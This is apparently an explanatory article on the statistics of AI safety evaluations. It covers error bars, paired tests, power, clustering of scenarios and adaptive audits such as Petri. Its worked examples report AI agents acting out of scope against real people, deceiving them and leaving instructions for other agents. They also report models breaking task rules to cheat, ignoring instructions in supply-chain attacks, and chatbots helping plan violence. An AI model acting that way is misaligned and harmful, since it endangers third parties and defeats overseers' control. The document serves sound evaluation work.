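Readers often skip this calculation and check whether the two models' error bars overlap. They conclude that the models differ if the bars don't overlap, and that the difference could be due to chance if the bars do.

The second conclusion is often wrong. If both estimates have the same standard error, SE, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are more than 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(SE² + SE²), or 1.41 SE, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore means using a threshold of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

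Two models' intervals can overlap even when a test finds evidence of a difference. If the models fail 2 and 10 times in 40 runs each, their Wilson intervals are 1.4% to 16.5% and 14.2% to 40.2%, which overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 2.5%. Comparing the intervals also ignores whether the models failed on the same scripts, which can matter even more.

### The probability that B is worse

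With a Bayesian calculation, the tester can also give the probability that B's failure rate is higher than A's. Under the neutral prior, A's posterior is Beta(4, 38), as before, and B's is Beta(10, 32). To estimate the probability, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand random values from each posterior, pairing them up and counting how often B's value is higher. The exact probability here is 96.7%.

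We can use the same draws to answer more practical questions. The probability that B's rate is at least 5 points higher is about 88%, and the middle 95% of the differences runs from about −1 to 30 points, nearly the same as Newcombe's interval.

A probability of 97% sounds far more decisive than a p-value of 11% mainly because the two measure different things. The p-value counts uneven splits in both directions, so it is fairer to compare the 3.3% probability that A is worse with the one-sided p-value of 5.7% in the table of splits. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by the statistician Patricia Altham that explains the remaining difference. Fisher's one-sided p-value exactly equals the Bayesian probability that A is worse under a prior strongly biased towards A being bad and B being good, whereas the 3.3% comes from a neutral prior.

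But it assumes that every combination of the two rates is equally plausible, so that before the test a gap of 50 points was quite likely and a gap of exactly zero had no chance. Suppose another tester thinks the rates are equally likely to be identical or different, and keeps the neutral prior for each case. After the same 80 runs, she should put 48% on identical rates, 50% on B being worse and 2% on A being worse. Her prior is too extreme, because two different models probably never have exactly the same failure rate. But many pairs of models are close, and a tester who believes that should report a probability below 97% that B is worse.

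### The gain from using the same scripts

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of 40 runs are independent. It is appropriate when each model was tested on different scenarios, or when a report gives only totals. The hypothetical tester used the same 40 scripts for both models, so she can do better by comparing the results script by script.

McNemar's exact test compares two models run on the same scripts. It uses only the discordant scripts, those on which exactly one model failed, because the others don't favour either model. If the models are equally safe, each discordant script is equally likely to be a failure by A or by B. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama, describes the test this way and notes that it controls for how hard each item is.

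If B failed on all three scripts that A failed on, then six scripts remain and B is the loser on every one. Six tosses all landing on B's side have a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, and doubling this for the two-sided test gives 3.1%. The result depends entirely on how many failures the models share:

| Scripts both models failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Standard error of the difference | McNemar p-value |
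|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 5.6 points | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6.7 points | 7.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 points | 10.9% |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 8.3 points | 14.6% |

In every row, A failed 3 times and B failed 9 times. A reader who sees only "3 of 40 and 9 of 40" can't tell which row applies. This is a good reason to publish the result for every script.

Sharing helps because some scripts are hard for any model. If the tester happens to write many hard ones, both failure counts go up and the difference between them changes much less. Miller expresses this through the variance of the difference:

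Var(difference) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same scripts. If they tend to fail on different ones, as in the last row of the table, it is negative and the paired standard error exceeds the unpaired one of 7.8 points. The tester should still use the paired test, because the evidence in that row really is weaker. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on the same set of documents, calls an unpaired test on such data both invalid and less powerful. When failures overlap, using an unpaired test usually means missing real differences rather than finding false ones.

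*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on public tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paired analysis needed fewer questions in all 40, and the unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many. Pairing may help less in safety tests with rare failures, because the correlation between the two models' results can be limited. If model A fails in 7.5% of runs and model B in 22.5%, the correlation can't exceed 0.53, even if B fails on every script where A fails.

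A difference between two models cannot be significant at the 5% level unless they get different results on at least six scripts. With only five discordant scripts, the two-sided p-value is at least 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, even if all five favor the same model.

The exact version matters here because the common shortcut, a bell-curve approximation to the coin-toss calculation, is unreliable for small counts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to the exact version below 25 discordant pairs. The choice occasionally matters in large tests too. Kotawala compared Google's Gemma 7B with Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions and found a difference of 0.46 points. The approximate test gives a p-value of 4.9% and the exact test 5.4%, so whether the difference is significant at the usual 5% threshold depends on which test is used.

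### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing such a difference one time in five.

The number of runs needed follows from the bell curve. Let d be the true difference between the failure rates and n the number of runs per model, with separate scripts for each model. The standard error of the observed difference is

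SE = √( [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / n )

The result is significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 SE. Observed differences scatter around d, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 SE below d. For a power of 80%, that point has to coincide with the threshold:

d − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so d = 2.80 SE

Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / d²

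where 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. For rates of 7.5% and 22.5%, the bracket is 0.069 + 0.174 = 0.244 and d² is 0.0225, so n is about 85. The d² in the denominator makes small differences expensive, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| True failure rates | Runs per model for 80% power (formula) | Power of Fisher's test with 40 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% and 29.2% | 40 | 72% |
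| 7.5% and 22.5% | 85 | 37% |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 5% |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | practically 0% |

The last column is the total probability of all pairs of counts that are significant under Fisher's test. It is lower than the value from the formula because Fisher's test is stricter than a test based on the bell curve. A tester who plans to use Fisher's test needs more runs, about 100 per model instead of 85 in the second row.

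The rates in the top row come from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the permitted scope of a simulated exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. About 40 independent runs per model are enough to detect a gap that large fairly reliably, so small comparisons can work when the models' rates are very different.

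Most gaps are smaller. AISI also counted how often models cheated in its hacking tests, meaning they went outside the task's scope or broke its explicit rules to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 8,100 runs per model.

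Rare failures require even more runs. When one model fails half as often as the other, the number of runs needed per model is roughly 47 divided by the higher rate, or 4,700 for a rate of 1%. That is about 16 times the 300 clean runs needed to rule out a 1% rate for a single model. Kaur estimates how often eight public sets of safety questions would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 15% for a set of 250 questions to 59% for one of 2,100, all well below 80%. These figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have less power. Kaur assumes the 1% rate, and the sets measure different things.

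Developers can run larger tests of their own models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If each model attempted every task once, the test was large enough to detect a halving from a rate as low as 0.1%, which takes about 47,000 runs per model.

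Pairing reduces these numbers when the models share their failures. With pairing, the bracket in the formula becomes the share of discordant scripts minus d². If B fails on every script that A fails on, the number of runs in the second row of the table drops from 85 to 45, or to 52 with McNemar's exact test. If they never fail on the same script, it rises to 97. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired comparison when it tested chatbots with and without an added safety layer. It set a minimum of 197 risky conversations per model to detect a modest improvement, equivalent to 10% against 17%. This is enough if the paired results have a correlation of about 0.5. With no correlation, the study would need about 390.

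All these calculations require the tester to choose, before the test, the size of the difference it should be able to detect. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Using the difference found in an earlier small test is risky because small tests tend to exaggerate differences.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

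Suppose A's true failure rate is 10% and B's is 15%. With 40 runs each, the formula gives a power of about 10%, and the power of Fisher's test is only 5%.

When a test this weak does produce a significant result, the estimated gap is far too large. With 40 runs per model, the smallest gap that is significant under Fisher's test is 15 points, with 0 failures for A and 6 for B. If A fails once, B has to fail 8 times, and if A fails 3 times, B has to fail 11 times. Every significant result overstates the true gap of 5 points at least threefold. When B looks significantly worse, the observed gap averages 20 points, four times the true gap. In about 3% of significant results, A wrongly looks worse.

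The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call these errors of magnitude and errors of sign. Both can occur without misconduct by the tester. If twenty teams each ran this comparison, about one would get a significant result, and that team would be the most likely to publish. If only that team published, readers would read that B fails 20 points more often than A and would not see the other nineteen results. Larger tests mostly solve the problem. With 680 runs per model, a significant result overstates a 5-point gap by only about an eighth on average.

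Counts from a recent AISI investigation need careful interpretation. After a security incident during its own tests, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had acted outside the permitted scope in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 2%, so chance alone is not a very good explanation. But the observed rates, 21% and 3%, differ by a factor of seven, and the ratio would probably be smaller in a repeat. AISI was also investigating an incident and had not planned to compare the two models. A reader who picks out a striking contrast afterwards has in effect looked at many possible contrasts, and the p-value doesn't allow for that.

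Mythos 5 took 17 out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in the same run. Counting actions makes the contrast look even starker, but actions within one run are not separate observations.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

Two models can show "no significant difference" because they are equally safe or because the test had too few runs to detect a difference. A company whose model is less safe than a competitor's therefore has an incentive to run fewer conversations, since that makes this result more likely.

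Equal failure counts are also weak evidence that two models are equally safe. If both models failed in 6 of 40 runs, the p-value would be 1, but Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would run from 16 percentage points in A's favour to 16 in B's.

In an equivalence test, the tester presumes that the two models differ by an important amount unless the data show otherwise. Before the test, she states a margin, the largest difference she would consider unimportant, such as 5 percentage points. She then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that B is worse by 5 points or more and one to rule out that A is. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

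The 90% interval for the difference between A and B runs from 1.7 to 28.2 points. The tester could claim equivalence only with a margin above 28 points, which is too large to be acceptable. Even if each model had failed 6 times, the interval would extend 13 points on either side of zero. Forty runs per model are too few to show that two models with failure rates like these are about equally safe.

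The number of runs needed comes from a similar formula. If both models truly fail at the same rate p and the margin is M, then for 80% power

n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / M²

The constant is (1.645 + 1.28)², where 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests and 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failing each of them. For two models that each fail in 10% of runs, a margin of 5 points requires about 620 runs per model, and a margin of 2 points about 3,900. A developer who only needs to show that a new model is not much worse than the old one can drop one of the two tests. The remaining test, called a non-inferiority test, requires about 450 runs per model for a margin of 5 points.

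The margin has to reflect how serious the failure is and how often it occurs. Five percentage points may be tolerable if the failure is an overly agreeable reply and both models fail fairly often. But if one model helps with weapons in 1% of runs and another in 5%, a tester using the same margin could call them equivalent, although the second helps five times as often.

A tester who has too few runs for an equivalence test can still report a null result honestly. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change when they pass between language models, found a difference of 0.009 on its scale with 172 paired observations (95% interval −0.014 to 0.033). The paper reports that the study could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.033 or more, and that its data can't distinguish a small effect from none. By the paper's estimate, detecting an effect as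 small as the observed one would take 10 to 15 times as many observations.

Computing the power of a finished test at the difference it found is less useful, and Kotawala warns against it. For A and B, this power is 37%. It is calculated from the same two counts as the p-value, so it adds no information about why the result was not significant or whether the models differ.

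## Counting independent observations

Until now, each of model A's 40 runs has come from a different story. Stories take time to write, so the tester might instead write 10 and run each four times. If A failed 3 of these 40 runs, the Wilson formula would still give an interval of 2.6% to 19.9%, which would be too narrow. A model that handles the sleepless man well on the first try will probably do so on the next three, so the tester learns less from four runs of his story than from one run each of four stories. The 40 runs could easily give only as much information as 16 independent ones.

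### Variation between scenarios and between repeats

A model has its own failure rate in each scenario. It might fail one time in two with the radio presenters and never with suspicious neighbours. Write τ² for the variance of these rates across all the scenarios the tester could have written, and σ² for the variance between repeats of a single scenario, averaged over scenarios. The two add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. With S scenarios and R repeats of each, the variance of the observed share is

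Var(p̂) = τ²/S + σ²/(S × R)

Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second. The τ²/10 term remains no matter how often the tester repeats her 10 stories, because she can't learn from them how the model would handle a different one.

Suppose model A's true failure rate is 7.5% and half of the variance lies between scenarios:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
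|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, once each | 10 | 8.3 points |
| 10 scenarios, 4 times each | 40 | 6.6 points |
| 10 scenarios, 100 times each | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
| 40 scenarios, once each | 40 | 4.2 points |

A thousand runs of 10 stories give a less precise estimate than 40 runs of 40 stories.

Miller splits the variance in the same way and works through a case where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

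Some testers lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to remove the variation between repeats. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, with true/false questions, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single random answer per question also has a total variance of 1/4, so the tester gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by repeating questions. She has also measured the model at a temperature its users may not have.

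Repeats are enough when the claim covers only the scenarios in the test, but most published claims are broader. If a regulator publishes a fixed list of 10 situations and asks how often a model fails on that list, the result doesn't need to generalize to other situations, so the first term disappears.

Comparing two models on the same scenarios removes part of the problem, as it did for paired scripts. But some scenarios will happen to suit one model better than the other, and repeating those scenarios won't correct for this.

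### The design effect

The intra-scenario correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

At ρ = 0, all scenarios are equally hard, and repeating one is as informative as running a new one. A repeat adds no information at ρ = 1, because the model always fails in some scenarios and never in the others. For a model with an overall failure rate of 7.5%, ρ = 0.5 means that after one failure in a scenario, a second run of it fails 54% of the time.

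Substituting ρ into the variance formula, and writing n for the total number of runs and m for the number of runs per scenario, gives

Var(p̂) = [ p(1 − p) / n ] × [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

The first bracket is the variance for independent runs. The second is the design effect, a term from survey research, where people in the same household or village also tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. For 10 scenarios run four times each, with a correlation of 0.5:

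design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

effective sample size = 40 / 2.5 = 16

| 40 runs divided into | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, once each | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 scenarios, twice each | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| 10 scenarios, 4 times each | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 scenarios, 10 times each | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 scenario, 40 times | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective sample size can replace n in the Wilson formula. Using 16 instead of 40 widens model A's interval from 2.6%–19.9% to 1.5%–29.9%.

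A test without failures needs the same correction. The upper limit on the failure rate is 7.2% for 40 independent clean runs, but 17% for 16. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to count each scenario as one observation, which gives a limit of 26% for 10 clean scenarios.

The correction can be large on public tests of ability. Miller reports that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5. The set's 2,500 questions are 250 problems in ten languages, and they measure a model's overall score about as precisely as 700 independent questions would. The implied correlation between scores on versions of the same problem is 0.28. On DROP, which asks many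 questions about each passage of text, the standard error became 3.05 times as large, which gives a design effect of about 9.

Safety tests may well have higher correlations than this, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request sometimes changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude, which also suggests higher correlations. A tester without her own data could assume a correlation of 0.5 and show how her result changes at 0.2 and 0.8.

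### Clustered standard errors

A tester who has repeated her scenarios doesn't have to assume a correlation. Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups, estimate the effect of the grouping from the results. For each scenario, she takes the number of failures, subtracts the number expected from the overall share, and squares the difference:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ (failures in the scenario − runs in the scenario × p̂)² )

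The version in Miller differs only by a tiny correction. The formula counts each scenario as one observation if all its runs agree, and gives roughly the ordinary standard error if the runs are unrelated.

For model A, the expected number of failures per scenario is 4 × 0.075 = 0.3. The result depends on where the 3 failures occurred:

| Model A's 3 failures in 10 scenarios | Clustered standard error |
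|---|---|
| All in one scenario | 7.1 points |
| Two in one scenario, one in another | 5.1 points |
| In three different scenarios | 3.6 points |

The ordinary standard error is 4.2 points. The clustered one in the last row is smaller, very likely because the failures happened to land in different scenarios. It doesn't show that grouping the runs made the test more informative, since three failures are far too few to estimate how strongly runs of the same scenario resemble one another.

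With few scenarios, clustered standard errors also tend to be too small, and economists who rely on them often want 40 or more groups. In an extreme case, if a model always fails on one scenario in ten and never on the rest, a random sample of ten scenarios will include no failures 35% of the time, and the clustered standard error will then be zero. A partial remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from Student's t distribution, using the number of scenarios minus one as the degrees of freedom. For 10 scenarios the multiplier is 2.26, but this makes no difference when the standard error is zero.

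### Multilevel models

A multilevel model describes the scenarios and the runs within them in a single equation. For a comparison of A and B it could be

log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + β × (1 for model B, 0 for model A) + u_s

Here p is the failure rate of one model in scenario s, μ sets model A's general level, β is the difference between the models, and u_s is the extra difficulty of the scenario. The u_s follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. Software estimates μ, β and ω together. This approach works well with unequal numbers of runs, and the tester can add terms for other effects, such as the judge or a story that suits one model.

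The weak point is again the estimate of ω, the variation between scenarios. If A's 3 failures fall in three different scenarios, the best-fitting value of ω for A's data is exactly zero, and the model then treats all 40 runs as independent. A Bayesian version avoids this by starting from a prior for ω, but with 10 scenarios the answer depends heavily on that prior, so the tester should try more than one prior and report how much the answer changes.

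Readers can also misinterpret μ. It describes a scenario of median difficulty, and the average failure rate can be much higher. If a model fails 1.8% of the time in a scenario of median difficulty and ω is 2, its average failure rate over all scenarios is 6.8%, because a minority of hard scenarios produces most of the failures.

### A simpler test for few scenarios

A tester comparing two models on a handful of scenarios can reduce each scenario to one number, B's failures minus A's. Suppose that, over 10 scenarios run four times with each model, the differences are 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and five zeros. They add up to 6 because B failed 9 times and A failed 3 times. If the models were equally safe, each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign, however similar the runs within a scenario were. The five nonzero differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and 8 of them give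 a total of at least 6 or at most −6. The p-value is therefore 8/32, or 25%.

Fisher's test gave 11% for the same totals because it treated the 80 runs as independent. The sign-flipping test uses each scenario as one observation and, like McNemar's test, can give a significant result only if the models differ in at least six scenarios.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

If adding a new scenario takes no more effort or money than repeating an old one, the tester should run each scenario only once. No other way of dividing a fixed number of runs gives a smaller variance, as the table of effective sample sizes shows.

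New scenarios usually cost more. Let c_S be the cost of writing one and c_R the cost of running it once and judging the transcript. The number of repeats that gives the smallest variance for the money is

R = √( (c_S / c_R) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Suppose a story takes 90 minutes to write and each run takes 10 minutes. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives √(9 × 1), or 3 runs per story. In 40 hours, the tester can write 20 stories and run each three times, for an effective sample size of 30. If she ran each story only once, she would have time for 24 stories, for an effective size of 24. If she ran each one 10 times, she would have time for only 12 stories, and her 120 runs would give an effective size of about 22.

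By running some of the stories twice, she can also roughly estimate the correlation and see whether a story that produced a failure does so every time or only occasionally.

The savings disappear if the new scenarios are only reworded versions of old ones. If the tester turns the radio presenters into television presenters and the sleepless man into a sleepless woman, the situation hardly changes. Stories written from one template belong in one group when she computes the uncertainty.

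### Eighteen scenarios for ten chatbots

An investigation of chatbots and planned violence shows how much the grouping can matter. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots for *Killer Apps*, a report published in March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They sorted the responses into three groups, which the data graphics site Voronoi lists as assisted, refused and not actionable.

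Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did best, refusing in 49 of 72 cases (68.1%), according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The researchers ran each of 18 scenarios twice per chatbot, and each conversation ended with two requests for help. That makes 72 responses per chatbot and 720 in all, which matches Gizmodo's total.

The other percentages fit this reading. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the report's key findings, lists a 54% refusal rate for Snapchat's My AI, which matches 39 of 72 responses (54.2%). Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses, which matches 70 of 72. Counting 36 conversations once each could not produce Claude's 68% or My AI's 54%, so the percentages must refer to individual responses.

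The 72 responses per chatbot therefore come from only 36 conversations in 18 scenarios, and the 18 scenarios may cover fewer than 18 separate situations. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that nine were set in the United States and nine in Ireland. Gizmodo describes an American and an Irish conversation that both concern a bullied pupil and an attack at a school. If every American scenario had a similar Irish counterpart, nine would be a fairer count.

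| Assumption about Claude's 72 responses | Effective number | 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 72 | 56.6% to 77.7% |
| 18 scenarios, correlation 0.5 | 28.8 | 49.8% to 82.1% |
| 18 scenarios, responses in each always agree | 18 | 45.1% to 84.7% |
| 9 scenarios, responses in each always agree | 9 | 36.6% to 88.7% |

The third and fourth rows are limits rather than realistic estimates. Forty-nine is not a multiple of four, so at least one scenario must have produced a mixture of responses. The second row is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the data fall just short of showing that Claude refuses more than half the time in such situations. For My AI, the interval is 42.7% to 65.2% even if all 72 responses are independent, so the statement that it "typically" refuses describes the test and may not hold beyond it.

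The largest differences between chatbots remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction. Perplexity assisted in every response, while Claude assisted in at most 23 of 72, since it refused the other 49. If each scenario counts as one observation, this is roughly 18 of 18 against 6 of 18, and Fisher's test gives a p-value far below 0.1%. With only nine scenarios, it would be 9 of 9 against 3 of 9, and the p-value would still be 0.9%. My AI also differs clearly from Perplexity, with a p-value of about 3% in the nine-scenario case. Meta AI's results were so close to Perplexity's that, with 18 scenarios, comparing Claude and My AI with Meta AI instead gives much the same results.

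Smaller differences are not statistically significant once correlation between responses is taken into account, and some are not significant even if all responses are independent. Claude refused 14 percentage points more often than My AI. A test based on the bell curve gives a p-value of 9% for that difference if all responses are independent and 28% if their correlation is 0.5. Perplexity and Meta AI differ by only two responses, which is too few to tell which is worse.

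ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika lie in between. All ten chatbots together assisted about 75% of the time, so these six averaged about 80%. Comparing a chatbot at exactly that rate with Claude would give a p-value of about 2% if there are 18 separate scenarios and about 15% if there are nine. For a chatbot that assisted in only 40 of 72 responses, the p-value would be 0.4% if the responses were independent and 7% if they had a correlation of 0.5. Since every chatbot was tested on the same scenarios, comparing results scenario by scenario might distinguish more of the chatbots.

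Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, and no other chatbot did so. That difference is hard to attribute to chance. But Gizmodo notes that the researchers had the service play only one character, a figure from a Japanese comic series. All 72 responses are therefore grouped under one character, so readers cannot tell whether the encouragement came from the service in general or from this role. A few conversations with each of ten different characters would have helped more than any number of extra conversations with the same one.

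### When one run affects the next

Repeats of a scenario resemble one another because they share a starting point. One run can also influence another directly, as happened in AISI's cyber tests of July 2026. The agents had to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In 10 runs, agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the permitted scope and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, in some cases by trying to deceive them.

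If the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and the 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol were independent events, equally likely in any of the two models' 78 runs, the p-value for a split this uneven would be about 0.2%. But AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent that continues for hours can add many actions to the total, so the 17-to-2 split largely reflects how long one agent continued.

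Counting runs avoids that problem and gives the earlier comparison of 9 in 43 with 1 in 35, which had a p-value of 2%. But even that p-value is valid only if the runs don't affect each other, and here some did. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

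A few such links can change the result. Suppose two of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because of what earlier agents had left behind. Without those two, the comparison is 7 of 41 against 1 of 35, and the p-value becomes 6%.

One company's model also influenced the other's. OpenAI (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Without that credential, the Sol run might have stayed within bounds. If we exclude that run and keep the other nine, the p-value falls to 0.4%. The dependence could therefore be hiding a difference between the models or exaggerating one. No standard correction can determine which, because the formulas for repeated scenarios assume that separate scenarios don't affect one another.

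The runs also differed in ways unrelated to the model. In some, a misconfigured prompt made the task falsely appear unsolvable without going beyond its intended scope. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the gap comes from the prompts. AISI doesn't think the misconfiguration explains all of the behavior, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also ended all the runs within an hour of the security alert, so some agents may have had less time than others to go out of scope.

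AISI used only two cyber ranges, an existing one and a new one. If Mythos 5's 43 runs were divided about evenly between them, a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same range would reduce their effective number to about 14. The sign-flipping test can't give a p-value below 50% with two scenarios. AISI would have learned little about how the models compare on a third range, however many runs it had added on these two.

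The five other models took none of the 19 actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of fewer than nine each. Even nine independent runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28%.

AISI describes a small number of events under very specific conditions, with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, and says its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It concludes that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which requires only one genuine case. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it makes no claim about which model is safer.

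AISI now plans finer controls on internet access and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These changes are meant to prevent harm, but they would also make later comparisons easier to interpret, because agents would have fewer ways to leave things for one another and fewer runs would start from a faulty prompt.

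## Tests that adapt to the model

Every model receives the same twelve messages from the sleepless man. In an adaptive test, an auditor (a person or another model) reads each reply before deciding what to write next, whether to start again and when to stop. GAO's investigators worked this way, and companies now use language models to do it thousands of times. Adaptive tests can find failures that any fixed script would miss, but their failure rates are harder to compare because each rate depends partly on the auditor.

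### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that runs adaptive tests automatically. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe a scenario and often the behaviour to look for. In one seed, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that his doctor is poisoning him. The audit then has four steps:

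1. The auditor, a language model, fills in the details. It invents names and background and, if the target model is to act as an agent, simulated tools and files.
2. The auditor sends a message and the target model replies.
3. The auditor reads the reply and chooses what to do. It can continue, change its approach, rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, or end the audit.
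4. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript, picks out important passages and scores the target from 1 to 10 on 36 aspects of behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

The rewind matters most for the statistics because it gives the auditor another attempt at the same model, which has no memory of the previous one. Early versions of the auditor rarely used the rewind, so Anthropic changed the instructions to encourage earlier and more frequent use. An unchanged target model could then get a different score.

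### What the Petri pilot found

Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor, and the same five served as judges. Each target model therefore went through 555 audits and received 2,775 scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best results. Anthropic wrote in the technical post that they "roughly tie" across most aspects, but in its announcement it put Sonnet 4.5 ahead "by a slight margin" on the overall score for misaligned behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the worst scores for deceiving users. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.07 and Sonnet 4.5 about 0.01. These scores are average severities, not failure rates, and they depend on how many of the seeds give a model a chance to deceive. Anthropic considers them rarely useful for anything except comparing models.

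The charts show 95% confidence intervals, but the 2,775 scores per model come from only 111 scenarios. If the 25 scores for each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and intervals that treated every score as independent would need to be 3.6 times as wide. The wider intervals might still separate 0.07 from 0.01, but they would be unlikely to separate the top two models, which differ only slightly.

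Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B also often failed to use the simulated tools correctly, which made their results harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the pilot as an illustration of the testing tool, not a definitive benchmark.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, for 362 audits per model. This time Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were about tied for best overall, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Readers can't compare one model's score in one version with another model's score in the other, because the seeds, auditors and judges all changed.

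Anthropic's models ranked at or near the top both times, but Anthropic also built the tool, Petri, which raises a concern about bias. Using auditors and judges from several companies reduces this concern. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

### The same model under different auditors

A failure rate from an adaptive test describes one combination of auditor, target model and attempt budget (the number of tries, turns or restarts the auditor may use in one scenario). In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how much the auditor contributes to that rate. Their auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and their targets were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. Each combination had 20 runs of up to 60 turns. One behaviour they studied was sycophancy, defined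 here as a coding agent supporting a bad change to a program because the user insists.

When the auditors could draw on a real codebase for inspiration, the average sycophancy scores (1 to 10, higher is worse) were as follows:

| Auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash as target | Grok 4.5 as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.50 | 2.80 |

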